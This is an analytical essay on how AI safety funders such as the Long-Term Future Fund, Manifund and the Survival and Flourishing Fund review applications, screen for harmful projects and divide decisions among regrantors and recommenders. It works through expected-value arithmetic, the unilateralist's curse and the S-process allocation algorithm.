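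A first grant can also serve as a test. In July 2022, one applicant received $1,000 for three months of study, then $5,000 for another three months the following February. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in 2020, and by 2023 the fund had approved $220,000 for a year of his research. Habryka disagreed with much of Turner's approach, but supported him because he kept producing better work than Habryka had expected.

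The fund became much more selective in 2023. The table combines figures from Zhang and colleagues with those from two earlier reports, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*December 2021*) and by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (*April 2023*). The averages include some grants to organizations.

| Period | Share of all applications accepted | Share accepted after the first screen | Grants paid | Average grant |
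|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | no figure | 54% | 34 | about $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% | 327 | about $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 141 | about $38,000 |

The 37.4% may be too high. The fund's monthly averages imply nearly 1,200 applications in those 16 months, and 327 grants would be about 28% of that. Withdrawn or undecided applications may explain the difference. The rate later dropped partly because the fund raised its threshold when donations fell. The fund estimated that the new threshold would have ruled out 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022. A refusal in 2023 was therefore weaker evidence against an applicant than a refusal in early 2022.

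### How many hours a $40,000 grant justifies

Suppose an applicant asks for $40,000. The fund would value good research from this person at $100,000 and a failed project at nothing. After a first reading, the manager estimates a 40% chance of good research. The expected value is $40,000, the same as the amount requested, so without more information it makes no difference whether the fund pays or refuses.

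More review can help the manager decide. Let *a* be the chance that the review gives the right answer, whether the applicant is good or not. Funding a good applicant gains $60,000 and funding a poor one loses $40,000, so the review is worth:

0.4 × *a* × $60,000 − 0.6 × (1 − *a*) × $40,000 = $24,000 × (2*a* − 1)

The accuracy figures in this table are invented, but they reflect the likely pattern that the first few hours help most.

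| Hours of review | Chance of the right answer | Value of the review | Gain per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| 6 | 70% | $9,600 | $1,200 |
| 20 | 75% | $12,000 | $171 |
| 40 | 76% | $12,480 | $24 |

If an hour of the manager's time costs $100, 20 hours of review are worth paying for, but 40 are not. A manager with a queue of similar applications should stop after about six hours, because each hour would then gain much more if spent on the next application. For a $4,000 request with the same odds, every gain is a tenth as large, so even a manager with no queue should stop at six hours.

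Extra review is worth much less when the funding decision is already fairly clear. If the manager starts with an 80% chance of good research, a negative result from the six-hour review lowers it only to 63%. That is still above the 40% needed to break even, so the fund should make the grant either way and can skip the review. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund did roughly this, scoring applications less carefully when they were clearly above or below the threshold.

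The Long-Term Future Fund received about 90 applications a month in early 2023. If three-quarters passed the first screen, assessing them at even six hours each would take about 400 hours a month, or two and a half full-time jobs. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that in 2020 the fund received only about 50 applications in each of three rounds a year, and its managers were volunteers.

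### Mistakes that nobody sees

A funder can pay someone who produces nothing, or refuse someone who would have done well. Suppose the fund spends six hours reviewing each of 100 applicants like the one above, 40 of whom would do good research. It funds 28 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60. The 18 failed grants cost $720,000. The 12 good applicants it refuses would each have produced work worth $60,000 more than their grant, so those refusals also lose $720,000, although only the failed grants appear in the fund's records.

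Rejected applicants don't send progress reports, and their later careers are hard to interpret. Those who do well may not have needed the grant, and when others give up, the refusal looks correct even though the money might have made the difference. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions people who gave up on AI safety after training programmes turned them down, and nobody knows what they would have achieved if accepted.

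People hear about mistaken rejections when the applicant carries on anyway. Beth Barnes, for example, never got an interview for an internship at a big technology company, and managers at an AI lab discussed firing her. She later led the evaluations project that became METR.

Funders who fear visible failures will probably refuse too many applicants. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* described a similar problem in hiring, where recruiters who fear a bad hire favour people they already know. Critics who publicise failed grants, such as the one for the unfinished video game, may push grantmakers in the same direction. A fund that reports almost no failures is probably refusing many good applicants.

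### Whether study grants work

Study grants, which the Long-Term Future Fund called upskilling grants, pay people to learn rather than to produce research. The fund made one for $10,000 in early 2019 and many more from 2022 onward. The grants ranged from about $1,000 for three months to $110,000 for a year.

The argument for small grants to independent researchers is that they find talent cheaply. The fund described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university with some interest in the field and above-average but not exceptional ability. A fund manager can't tell from an application which of these people will become excellent researchers. Ten trial grants of $10,000 each cost $100,000, which may be good value if even one recipient becomes an excellent researcher who would otherwise have done something else.

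The argument against funding independent researchers is that people who study alone may lose direction. Larsen thought people were generally more productive in an organization than on their own, so he encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs as well. The fund's fictional examples of grants below its 2023 threshold included $85,000 for a computer science graduate whose earlier study grant had produced no substantial results. By contrast, MATS offers researchers who stay on after its main programme a mentor, help with managing their research, and an office.

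A study grant can also include a mentor. The fund paid one person $32,000 to continue a MATS project for four months with two mentors. This answers much of the objection, but the field is short of senior mentors, so funders can't arrange mentors for everyone.

Arb Research estimated that AI Safety Camp spends $12,000–30,000 for each new researcher it produces, and compared this with about $53,000 for a year of study on a Long-Term Future Fund grant. The comparison probably understates what the study grants cost per new researcher, because the camp's figure accounts for participants who don't become researchers, while the $53,000 is the cost of supporting one person, whatever the outcome. If six months of study costs $26,500 and one grantee in four becomes a researcher because of the grant, each new researcher costs $106,000. But the camp's figure depends on Arb's uncertain estimate of how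 many participants would have joined the field anyway, and the grantees may have been stronger candidates than the camp's participants.

In 2023 the fund's managers said they were working on a retrospective with a particular focus on study grants. They had checked informally and thought the grants were often useful, and they hoped to share figures within a few months. But the fund was unhappy with the evaluations it commissioned, and no review of the study grants seems to have appeared before it closed.

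*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* suggests testing a programme's effect by comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed, since their scores barely differ. Public profiles would show who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. None of the 17 programmes it examined had published any follow-up of rejected applicants.

A similar comparison is possible because the Long-Term Future Fund changed its funding threshold. An applicant who scored 2.3 would have received a grant in October 2022 but been refused that December. If the funded applicants with about that score went on to do much more AI safety work than the refused ones, the grants probably helped. The comparison would be rough, because the job market changed and managers may have scored differently over time. It would also need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, but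 it would cost very little compared with the grants.

Funders may soon have many more applicants to assess. The same audit cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, and some of them will want grants. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 in early 2023, but then averaged 75 over the following eleven months.

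Applicants can use AI to write a polished proposal in minutes. AI safety funders don't seem to have published figures on how many do. The Long-Term Future Fund used to accept "a particularly remarkable application" as evidence of skill, even from someone without experience or credentials. Funders now have good reason to give the writing less weight and to rely more on finished work, references and live conversation. That shift will hurt capable applicants without contacts or published work, because a good proposal used to be their best chance of standing out.

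## Screening for projects that could do harm

Some AI safety grants could do worse than waste money and make a catastrophe more likely. A project is net-negative if a funder expects it to do more harm than good. If Harbor Evals builds tests that nobody uses, the donors lose $100,000. But the grant might do more harm than good if AI companies use the tests to find out what their models can't do yet, and then train them to do it.

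A funder can tell a harmful project from a useless one by asking whether it would pay to stop the project if someone else were funding it. Nobody would pay to stop a useless project. Refusing to fund a useless project always saves the funder's money, but refusing to fund a harmful one prevents the harm only if nobody else funds it.

### Routes to harm

The most obvious way a safety project could do harm is by speeding up AI, which leaves less time to make it safe. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund thought the most likely example from technical safety research was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, but it also helped turn language models into popular products, and the manager was unsure whether its overall effect was good or bad.

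People can do as much harm as papers. The same manager pointed out that Yudkowsky had introduced DeepMind's founders, who were worried about AI safety, to their first funder, Peter Thiel. Training programmes run a similar risk when graduates join teams that make AI more capable. A course that produces eight safety researchers and two capabilities researchers does net harm if each capabilities researcher does more than four times as much harm as each safety researcher does good. But the course may deserve little of the blame, because a rich AI company could usually have hired someone else.

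A project can also provoke a backlash. Clumsy lobbying may turn lawmakers against AI safety as a whole, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had already put off some AI researchers.

Dangerous information is especially hard to take back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how staff at the *Progressive* magazine worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy from public scrutiny. An AI safety group faces a similar choice about whether to publish if it finds a reliable way to make a model explain how to build a weapon.

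A weak project that looks merely useless can still do harm by crowding out a better one. It may take up scarce mentors, draw researchers into unproductive work, or damage a good idea's reputation because its leader treats people badly.

### How the worst case changes the verdict

Take an invented project with a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 20% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. Its expected value is:

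0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = +2

The basic rule is to fund a project if its expected value is positive and no other use of the money does better. This project meets the first condition but could easily fail the second. A project that costs the same and has a 30% chance of +10 with no risk of harm has an expected value of +3, so it is the better grant even though it fails much more often.

The verdict depends heavily on the size of the harm, which is the number a grantmaker knows least about:

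| Harm in the worst case | Expected value |
|---|---|
| −20 | +5 |
| −50 | +2 |
| −70 | 0 |
| −100 | −3 |

Few grantmakers could justify a worst case of −50 rather than −100. Even if the harm stays at −50, the project is no longer worth funding if the chance of harm rises from 10% to just over 13% and the chance of success falls by the same amount.

Funders also can't avoid the problem by supporting only projects that are sure to help. The Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any action aimed at the long-term future could have much more than a 60–70% chance of turning out well, but warned readers not to rely on the exact figures. A fund can still do well by making many such grants. If each has a 60% chance of +1 and a 40% chance of −1, a hundred independent grants leave the fund ahead about 97% of the time. But the grants may all depend on the same belief, such as that training more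 researchers helps safety more than it helps AI companies. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance drops to 60%. A single grant that does 50 units of harm would also outweigh the expected gain from all hundred grants, which is 20 units.

### When the most optimistic funder decides

Applicants can take a harmful project to several funders, and a misjudgment by just one of them may be enough to get it funded. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

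In their model, a project has a true value *V*. Each of *N* funders estimates *V* with a random error and pays if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one funder pays for a harmful project is:

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose funders' errors in estimating a project's value are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's true value is −1. A single funder will mistakenly judge the project beneficial 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder makes this mistake is about 50% with four funders and 82% with ten. The risk rises even though no funder in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because one positive estimate is enough for the project to be funded.

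The remedies prevent some of these mistakes but also block good projects. These are the results for four funders under the same assumptions, for a project worth −1 and another worth +1:

| Rule | Chance of funding the bad project | Chance of blocking the good one |
|---|---|---|
| Any funder can pay if its estimate is above 0 | 50% | under 0.1% |
| Any funder can pay if its estimate is above 1 | 9% | 6% |
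| The average estimate must be above 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Any funder can veto | under 0.1% | 50% |

Giving every funder a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse: the most pessimistic funder decides, instead of the most optimistic. A veto makes sense for projects that could do enormous, irreversible harm, but it blocks far too many ordinary projects, especially controversial ones.

Blanket restrictions can also do harm. Oliver Habryka, who helped build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the fund had blocked all speculation grants, which are quick grants that chosen individuals can make outside the main annual round, to advocacy groups. He said that about 25 organizations had expected the money, and guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He also said the fund had permanently barred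 applicants who did anything resembling advocating violence, even in a fictional character's joke. A funder has good reason to fear being linked to violence, but Habryka thought such rules made people afraid to speak. He was planning a rival system, and he didn't explain the fund's reasons for the block.

Averaging does best in the table partly because the model assumes that every funder understands the project equally well. In practice, one funder may know the researcher while the other three are guessing, and averaging gives the best-informed judgement no more weight than the guesses. Averaging can also hide a warning. If three managers score a project +5 and the fourth gives it −3 because she has spotted a serious danger, the average is +3, enough to pass even the Long-Term Future Fund's highest threshold. A fund that averages scores could require a discussion whenever anyone gives a strongly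 negative score.

Consultation lets funders share what they know, including warnings about a project, before they decide. But it takes time, which hurts urgent projects, and some details are too sensitive or confidential to share. Funders may also copy whoever speaks first, so one mistaken objection can lead every funder to reject a project, and the applicant may never hear what the objection was.

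Funders can reduce the problem without talking to each other. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each could ask what the project would be worth if all the others had judged it less favourably, and fund it only if its estimated value clears a higher bar. If most possible projects have values near zero, the best bar for four funders is about 1, as in the table's second row. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that people who take others' inaction into account largely escape the curse. A funder can take inaction into account only if it knows that the others considered the project and held back because of possible harm.

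Some people think the unilateralist's curse usually does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that history may not support their case. A lot of progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and a vote among people with access to the Pentagon Papers would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking them. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that individual daring may have helped mainly because past societies were too deferential. In AI safety, a small circle of funders may ignore good outsiders, which is a reason to want many independent funders, but a new wave of donors would also give a dangerous project more chances to find a funder.

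The unilateralist's curse is weaker for projects that need several funders, because a single optimistic funder with $50,000 can pay for a risky paper but not for a lab. It is also weaker when funders share information, although none of them will catch a mistake they all make.

### What funders ask

Some funders ask applicants directly about harm. One application template used in the field includes a question about how likely the project is to be net negative for the world, with dangerous information and faster AI progress as examples. The instructions exclude ordinary failure, because a project has no downside risk if its worst realistic outcome is that it achieves nothing.

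Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance listed "project risks" as a criterion. Applicants had to show that they had identified the main ways their project could fail or do harm and could decide which mattered most, though the project didn't need to be risk-free. At the first stage, Open Philanthropy mainly assessed other criteria. Asking applicants about risks is worthwhile, but people who underestimate a project's dangers are more likely to propose it, so the applicants who most need screening may give the most reassuring answers.

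The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), where some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers planned to keep making grants, has a clearer policy. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund tries to screen out any grant with a high enough chance of doing great harm. Its main concerns are work that could speed up AI significantly and "safety-washing", which makes dangerous AI look safe. This policy is stricter than the expected-value rule because it could exclude the invented project with a 10% chance of −50, even though that project's expected value is positive. The stricter policy seems reasonable when estimates of the harm are so poor. However, ARM Fund doesn't say how high a chance is too high, so applicants and donors can't predict what it would refuse.

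A Long-Term Future Fund manager thought the fund was probably better at avoiding harm than most comparable funders. Managers flagged possible harms to each other, and this manager had found colleagues sensible about them. The fund also turned down a few grants for legal or public-relations reasons, and someone tried to find other funders for the most promising of these. Such referrals help when the obstacle is a rule that binds only one charity. But if a project could embarrass the whole field, the risk remains when another funder supports it.

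When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it didn't discuss grants that might do harm. The new managers may well screen for them, but a donor would have to ask how.

### Interpretability, benchmarks and start-ups

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models. Their work could reveal that a model is hiding its aims, which tests of its behaviour might miss. But someone who understands a model better may also be able to make it more capable. One call for safety proposals excluded work that helps safety mainly by improving performance on standard tasks. A reader pointed out that the rule would still allow insights into a model's workings that are more useful to capabilities teams than to safety teams.

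Some safety research also helps AI companies make their models more capable. Evaluators who count a company's use of such research as a success should ask which team uses it and for what. Funders could also ask researchers to consider, before publishing, who would benefit first. Rejecting the whole area for this reason would be a mistake, since AI companies already spend heavily on making models more capable and will continue without these grants.

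Benchmarks and capability evaluations raise a similar problem. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* asked for extremely hard tests of AI agents, ideally ones that would take world-class experts several days, covering risky abilities such as doing AI research and adapting to hostile environments. Governments can't set sensible rules without knowing what models can do. Critics object that such tests give companies a target to train towards. One critic who replied to Open Philanthropy also argued that evaluations contribute to ineffective governance, because they support company safety frameworks that the critic dismissed as safety-washing.

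Keeping a test's questions private makes it harder to train models on them, although a company can still learn what to work on from the score alone. A test of whether a model will sabotage its operators seems safer to publish than a test of whether it can do a programmer's job, because companies have much less commercial reason to want a high score on sabotage.

For-profit safety start-ups have customers and investors who may push them towards more capable AI. Critics often cite Anthropic, which was founded by people who cared about safety and now sells some of the most capable models. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, raises the same worry. Defenders often argue that commercial investors would have provided the money anyway, so safety-minded funders changed little. One critic accepted this about Anthropic's early funding but replied that investing in a company also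 endorses it and makes it harder to criticise later.

Chen argues that for-profits get more feedback from reality than many nonprofits because someone has to want what they sell. He also expects a richer nonprofit sector to need software and services that companies can provide. He runs an incubator for such projects, so he has an interest in this view. Revenue shows that customers value a product, but not that it reduces risk. A start-up that sells monitoring tools for AI agents might make the agents safer, or it might mostly persuade nervous companies to use more agents.

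### Epoch and Mechanize

Epoch AI studies trends in AI, such as how fast models improve. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI worldview investigations* and Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* together list four Open Philanthropy grants to the group, totaling $13.2 million. The latest, for $4.1 million over two years, dates from February 2025.

Two months later, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch to start Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data that would let AI automate the entire economy. Dyos (2025) reported on the backlash for *Fortune* in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. In *Jeroen W's Shortform*, Jeroen W feared a repeat of Anthropic, with people connected to effective altruism starting a company that makes AI more capable instead of protecting humanity. Other critics thought that money meant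 for safety had paid the founders' salaries while they developed the ideas behind the company. One of them clarified that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded Mechanize.

The founders' defence is that automation will bring great abundance and that people exaggerate the risks. They had said so openly, and Barnett was known for his contrarian views, so it is hard to accuse them of deceiving anyone. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who stayed, said that his staff held a range of views and that people worried about AI relied on Epoch's work. He gave the example of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI advances very quickly. He had also become more sceptical of AI risk and supported faster development.

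Whether the grants did net harm depends on how much they contributed to the founding of Mechanize and whether the company speeds up AI. On the scale used earlier, if Epoch's research was worth +10 and Mechanize's effect is −50, the grants did net harm only if they raised the chance of the three founders starting the company by more than 20 percentage points. The founders might have started it without the grants, using skills that were in demand elsewhere. Some commenters also thought Mechanize was too small to matter, since many start-ups try to automate work and most fail. If they are right, −50 greatly overstates the harm.

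A funder could have anticipated some of this, because the founders' views were public. Before renewing the grant, it could have asked what Epoch's staff hoped AI would lead to, and whether they could take unpublished benchmarks with them if they left. But screening staff for their opinions has drawbacks. A forecasting group that hires only people who fear AI is less likely to notice if the fear is wrong, and sceptics may not trust its results. One commenter asked whether an organization should return unspent money if its views have changed since raising it. Epoch had raised funds in 2023 to last until September 2025, long enough for its views to change. A funder could write such a condition into a long grant, although in this case the donors did get the research they paid for.

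### No funder's list of harmful grants

No AI safety funder appears to have published a finding that one of its own grants did more harm than good. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund admitted that the video game grant looked bad, but the complaint was that it had produced nothing. A manager who did discuss harm said that the fund hadn't tracked such cases well and couldn't name its ten worst grants, but was working on it. The fund closed without publishing such a list.

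Funders have good reason to protect small grantees from being publicly judged net harmful, but they could describe the cases without names or report how many applications they refused because of possible harm. If they do neither, a donor can't tell a fund that screens carefully from one that doesn't screen for harm at all.

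## Dividing the decision among regrantors and recommenders

A donor who has millions to give and doesn't want to rely on one grantmaker can divide the decision among several people. In regranting, each person, called a regrantor, gets a budget and decides alone which projects to fund. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (the "S" stands for simulation), several recommenders each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm turns their estimates into one list of grants. Under either system, one enthusiastic person can get a project funded, but in the S-process the other recommenders can argue against it first.

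### Regranting since 2022

Regranting became well known in this field through the FTX Future Fund, which was funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 the fund gave dozens of outside people their own budgets, often several hundred thousand dollars or more, to find projects its small staff would miss. The regrantors chose projects separately, but all their money came from the same source. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and some grantees never got the money they were expecting.

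Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. By July 2026, according to Manifund's public record, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant was about $15,000. In the latest yearly cycle, which began in spring 2025, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million. About half of these were for $5,000 or less, while the five largest projects received more than 40% of the money:

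| Project | Amount | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research on the transition to superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 |
| A feature film about people gradually losing control to AI | $100,000 | 2 |

Manifund looks for regrantors with good taste, time to make grants, and access to projects that others haven't seen. It has chosen some well-known people and some less connected people it considered promising. Its staff must approve each grant, but they mainly check that it is legal, charitable and unlikely to do serious harm, rather than repeating the regrantor's assessment. The person who approves a grant can also help fund it. For example, Austin Chen approved a project by AI Digest, which makes interactive explainers about AI, and gave it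 $10,000 from his own budget.

### Manifund's case for more regranting

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund asks for at least $2 million, which would let 10 to 15 regrantors start with $100,000 each. It would prefer $5 million, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for 20 more. Those starting budgets add up to $4 million, so most of the rest would presumably go to regrantors who choose grants well. Manifund also asks donors to put 5% towards its running costs.

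Its first argument is local knowledge. No grantmaker knows everyone, so Manifund expects the first $100,000 granted by each of many people to do more good than the last $100,000 granted by a professional. The grant to Lyptus fits this argument well, because Joel Becker, who works at METR, supplied all $150,000 and relied heavily on what his colleagues knew about the team. The argument fits the grants to Forethought and Lightcone less well, because both were already well known and the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported both in 2025. Two regrantors gave to Lightcone partly because it struggles to get money from the usual funders. That may be a good reason, but it reflects disagreement with those funders rather than local knowledge.

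This argument also supports small budgets better than large ones. If someone's first $100,000 goes to the best projects they know, their second $100,000 will probably go to worse ones. Yet the plan would put $3 million of its $5 million into $200,000 budgets. Proven regrantors may know enough good projects to use that much, but Manifund would have to show this separately.

Its second argument is that regrantors can act quickly. They need no committee and can approach people who haven't applied. Neel Nanda asked Forethought to apply, then gave it $200,000. In 2023 Becker spent $7,200 on five weeks' work by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. Low overheads matter most for tiny grants, such as the $500 that Ryan Kidd gave someone in October 2025 for emergency travel to a conference. For large grants, regrantors have less of an advantage now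 that Coefficient Giving can approve $10 million in 12 days.

Manifund's third argument is that it can grow without hiring. Giving a talented person a budget is easier than employing and managing them, and Manifund can later give more to those who choose well. But it is hard to tell who they are, because 15 or so grants each are too few to compare regrantors' hit rates. Manifund points to its start-up grant to Timaeus, which later merged with a group called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund estimates that the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme's whole budget to date. However, that estimate measures success by later fundraising, and four regrantors share the credit.

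Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish local knowledge from favouritism, because people usually know their friends' and colleagues' work best. When Lauren Mangla gave Lightcone $50,000, she disclosed that she worked at the AI Futures Project, which was collaborating with Lightcone. Some regrantors have also received funding. Gavin Leech got Manifund money for his research index, and Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn runs, got $335,000. A small field makes such overlaps likely, but also makes it harder for someone outside these circles to find a regrantor who knows their work.

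Several regrantors may also fund the same project without each investigating it. In March 2026, four of them gave about $10,000 each to Transluce for work on overseeing AI. They may have agreed to share the cost, or the other three may have followed the first one's lead.

Most regrantors have other jobs, so they can't spend long investigating a grant. That is fine for a $2,000 grant, but riskier when one person commits $100,000. Manifund publishes many of its regrantors' reasons, which at least lets outsiders question a grant.

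Mowshowitz considers regranting organizations a reasonable choice for small donors who don't want to do much research. He thinks they were clearly the wrong choice for him as a recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had already asked him to choose projects directly.

### How the S-process works

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the S-process, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*. Mowshowitz writes that Tallinn set up the fund largely so that other people would make his donation decisions and he wouldn't have to worry that people he talked to were trying to raise money. Regranting has the opposite effect, because fundraisers target anyone with a known budget.

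Tallinn first chooses the recommenders. In 2021 he selected them partly at random from people he thought would do well, mixing newcomers with people who had served before. The second round of 2023 had six recommenders, and 2025 had twelve.

Each recommender reads applications and draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do there. In the 2021 version of the software, a recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount after which more money would be useless, and how much the line between those points should bend. If *a* is the value of the first dollar, *m* is the amount after which money is useless and the line is straight, the next dollar after *x* dollars is worth:

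*a* × (1 − *x*/*m*)

The curve can't rise, so a recommender can't claim that the second $100,000 would do more good per dollar than the first. The 2021 round also included a "hold" option, which recommenders could value as they would an applicant if they thought the money would do more good in a later round.

The recommenders then meet several times, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends. The software shows them where they disagree most.

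The algorithm then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant for whom the next dollar has the highest value on that recommender's curve, counting money the applicant has already received through other recommenders. It repeats this until the budget runs out. A recommender's numbers matter only relative to each other, so doubling all of them would not change the allocation.

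The funder decides how much each recommender directs by drawing similar curves for the recommenders. Tallinn gives more turns to recommenders he trusts more, but the value of giving someone another turn falls as their total rises. In 2021, the most money any recommender directed was about twice the least. Tallinn can also adjust the final amounts or make other grants.

### Two recommenders, three applicants and $300,000

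Suppose Ana and Ben are the recommenders, and the funder splits $300,000 equally between them. The applicants are Harbor Evals, Quarry Lab and a training course, and all the curves are linear.

| | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Money becomes useless after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor Evals | 10 | 0 | $500,000 |
| Quarry Lab | 0 | 10 | $500,000 |
| Training course | 6 | 6 | $300,000 |

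The algorithm gives Ana's first $1,000 to Harbor and Ben's to Quarry. Every $50,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by 1. After $150,000, Ana's next dollar at Harbor would still be worth 7, more than the 6 she assigns to the course. Ben's next dollar at Quarry would also be worth 7. Both run out of money before the course becomes their best option, so it gets nothing.

Now suppose the funder trusts Ana more and lets her direct $240,000, leaving Ben with $60,000. Harbor's value falls to 6 after Ana's first $200,000, so the algorithm splits her last $40,000 equally between Harbor and the course. Ben still gives everything to Quarry.

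A third option is to average Ana's and Ben's curves and spend each dollar where the average is highest. The first dollar is then worth 5 at Harbor, 5 at Quarry and 6 at the course, so the first $50,000 goes to the course. Each applicant ends up with $100,000.

| Rule | Harbor | Quarry | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben direct $150,000 each | $150,000 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Ana directs $240,000, Ben $60,000 | $220,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
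| One average curve per applicant | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

With equal shares, Ben gets Quarry $150,000 even though Ana considers it worthless, and a course they both like fairly well gets nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) deliberately designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

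The approach makes sense for unusual research that most judges may misunderstand. It also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse, since one recommender who misjudges a project can get it funded even if the others consider it harmful. The others can argue against the project or publicly disendorse it, but they have no veto under the algorithm. In the 2023 announcement, each asterisk beside a grant means one recommender disendorsed it. If the same key applies to the 2025 list, two recommenders disendorsed the $667,000 recommended for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company.

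A less obvious flaw of taking turns is that Ana and Ben would each rather leave the course to the other, even though both would prefer the last row of the table to the first. By Ana's numbers, the $50,000 that Harbor loses was worth an average of 7.5 per dollar, and the $100,000 that the course gains is worth an average of 5. In thousands, she loses 375 and gains 500, and Ben's position is the same. But if Ana moved $50,000 to the course and Ben didn't, she would lose 375 and gain only 275.

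Recommenders who notice this problem can solve it by talking to each other, but they can also exploit it. If Ana expects Ben to fund a project they both like, she can pretend to value it less and spend her share on her own favourites. A recommender in the 2021 round thought that everyone had tried to cooperate rather than act strategically, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee cooperation.

### The 2025 round

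In the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also used a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant that spends its share according to the average of all twelve people's curves. This gives projects with broad, moderate support a better chance of being funded.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round had a Main Track and two smaller tracks, Fairness and Freedom, and applicants could ask to be considered for either of the smaller ones. The fund had expected to recommend $10–20 million but recommended $34.33 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at 86%.

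| Recommenders | People | Expected | Recommended | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12M | $14.97M | $2.5M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4M | $13.99M | $4.7M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4M | $1.80M | $0.6M |
| Synthetic Mean | none | no figure | $3.58M | none |

The average Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. The fund doesn't explain the gap, which could come from the recommenders' curves or from Tallinn's weighting or final adjustments. Recommenders also often funded applications outside their own track, so a donor can learn little from the tracks about what the money was for. Applications aimed at freedom, including those also aimed at fairness, received $11.82 million from all recommenders, so the Freedom recommenders must have sent at least $2.17 million to other applications.

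Some organizations received almost all of their funding through a few recommenders. The three Freedom recommenders provided $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, and $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. FAR.AI had broader support, with $676,000 of its $919,000 coming from the Synthetic Mean.

A small sum from one track doesn't prove that its recommenders disliked the applicant. Others may already have given the applicant enough that the recommenders saw better uses for their share. Recusals can also matter, since two of the six Main recommenders lead MIRI. The algorithm also boosted the totals of applicants who accepted matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if outside donors give too. Most of the money for MIRI, PIBBSS and FAR.AI took this form.

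### Speculation grants

A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes months, so the fund also has its own form of regranting. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 "speculators" with a combined budget of around $20 million, several times what Manifund's regrantors have given away since 2023. The programme began in 2022 with about 20 people and $4 million, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*.

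A speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request. It then counts as an advance on whatever the next round recommends. If speculators have given *Y* and the recommenders settle on *Z*, the fund recommends a further:

max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

The Center for AI Safety already had $433,911 in speculation grants when the 2025 round recommended $289,000 for it, so it got nothing more but could keep the full $433,911. Seven organizations together ended up with $590,000 more than the round recommended for them.

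Applicants need a speculation grant to be sure that the recommenders will consider them. About half of the organizations recommended in 2025 had received $40,000 or less in speculation grants, and speculators may have made some of these grants mainly to get the applicant into the round.

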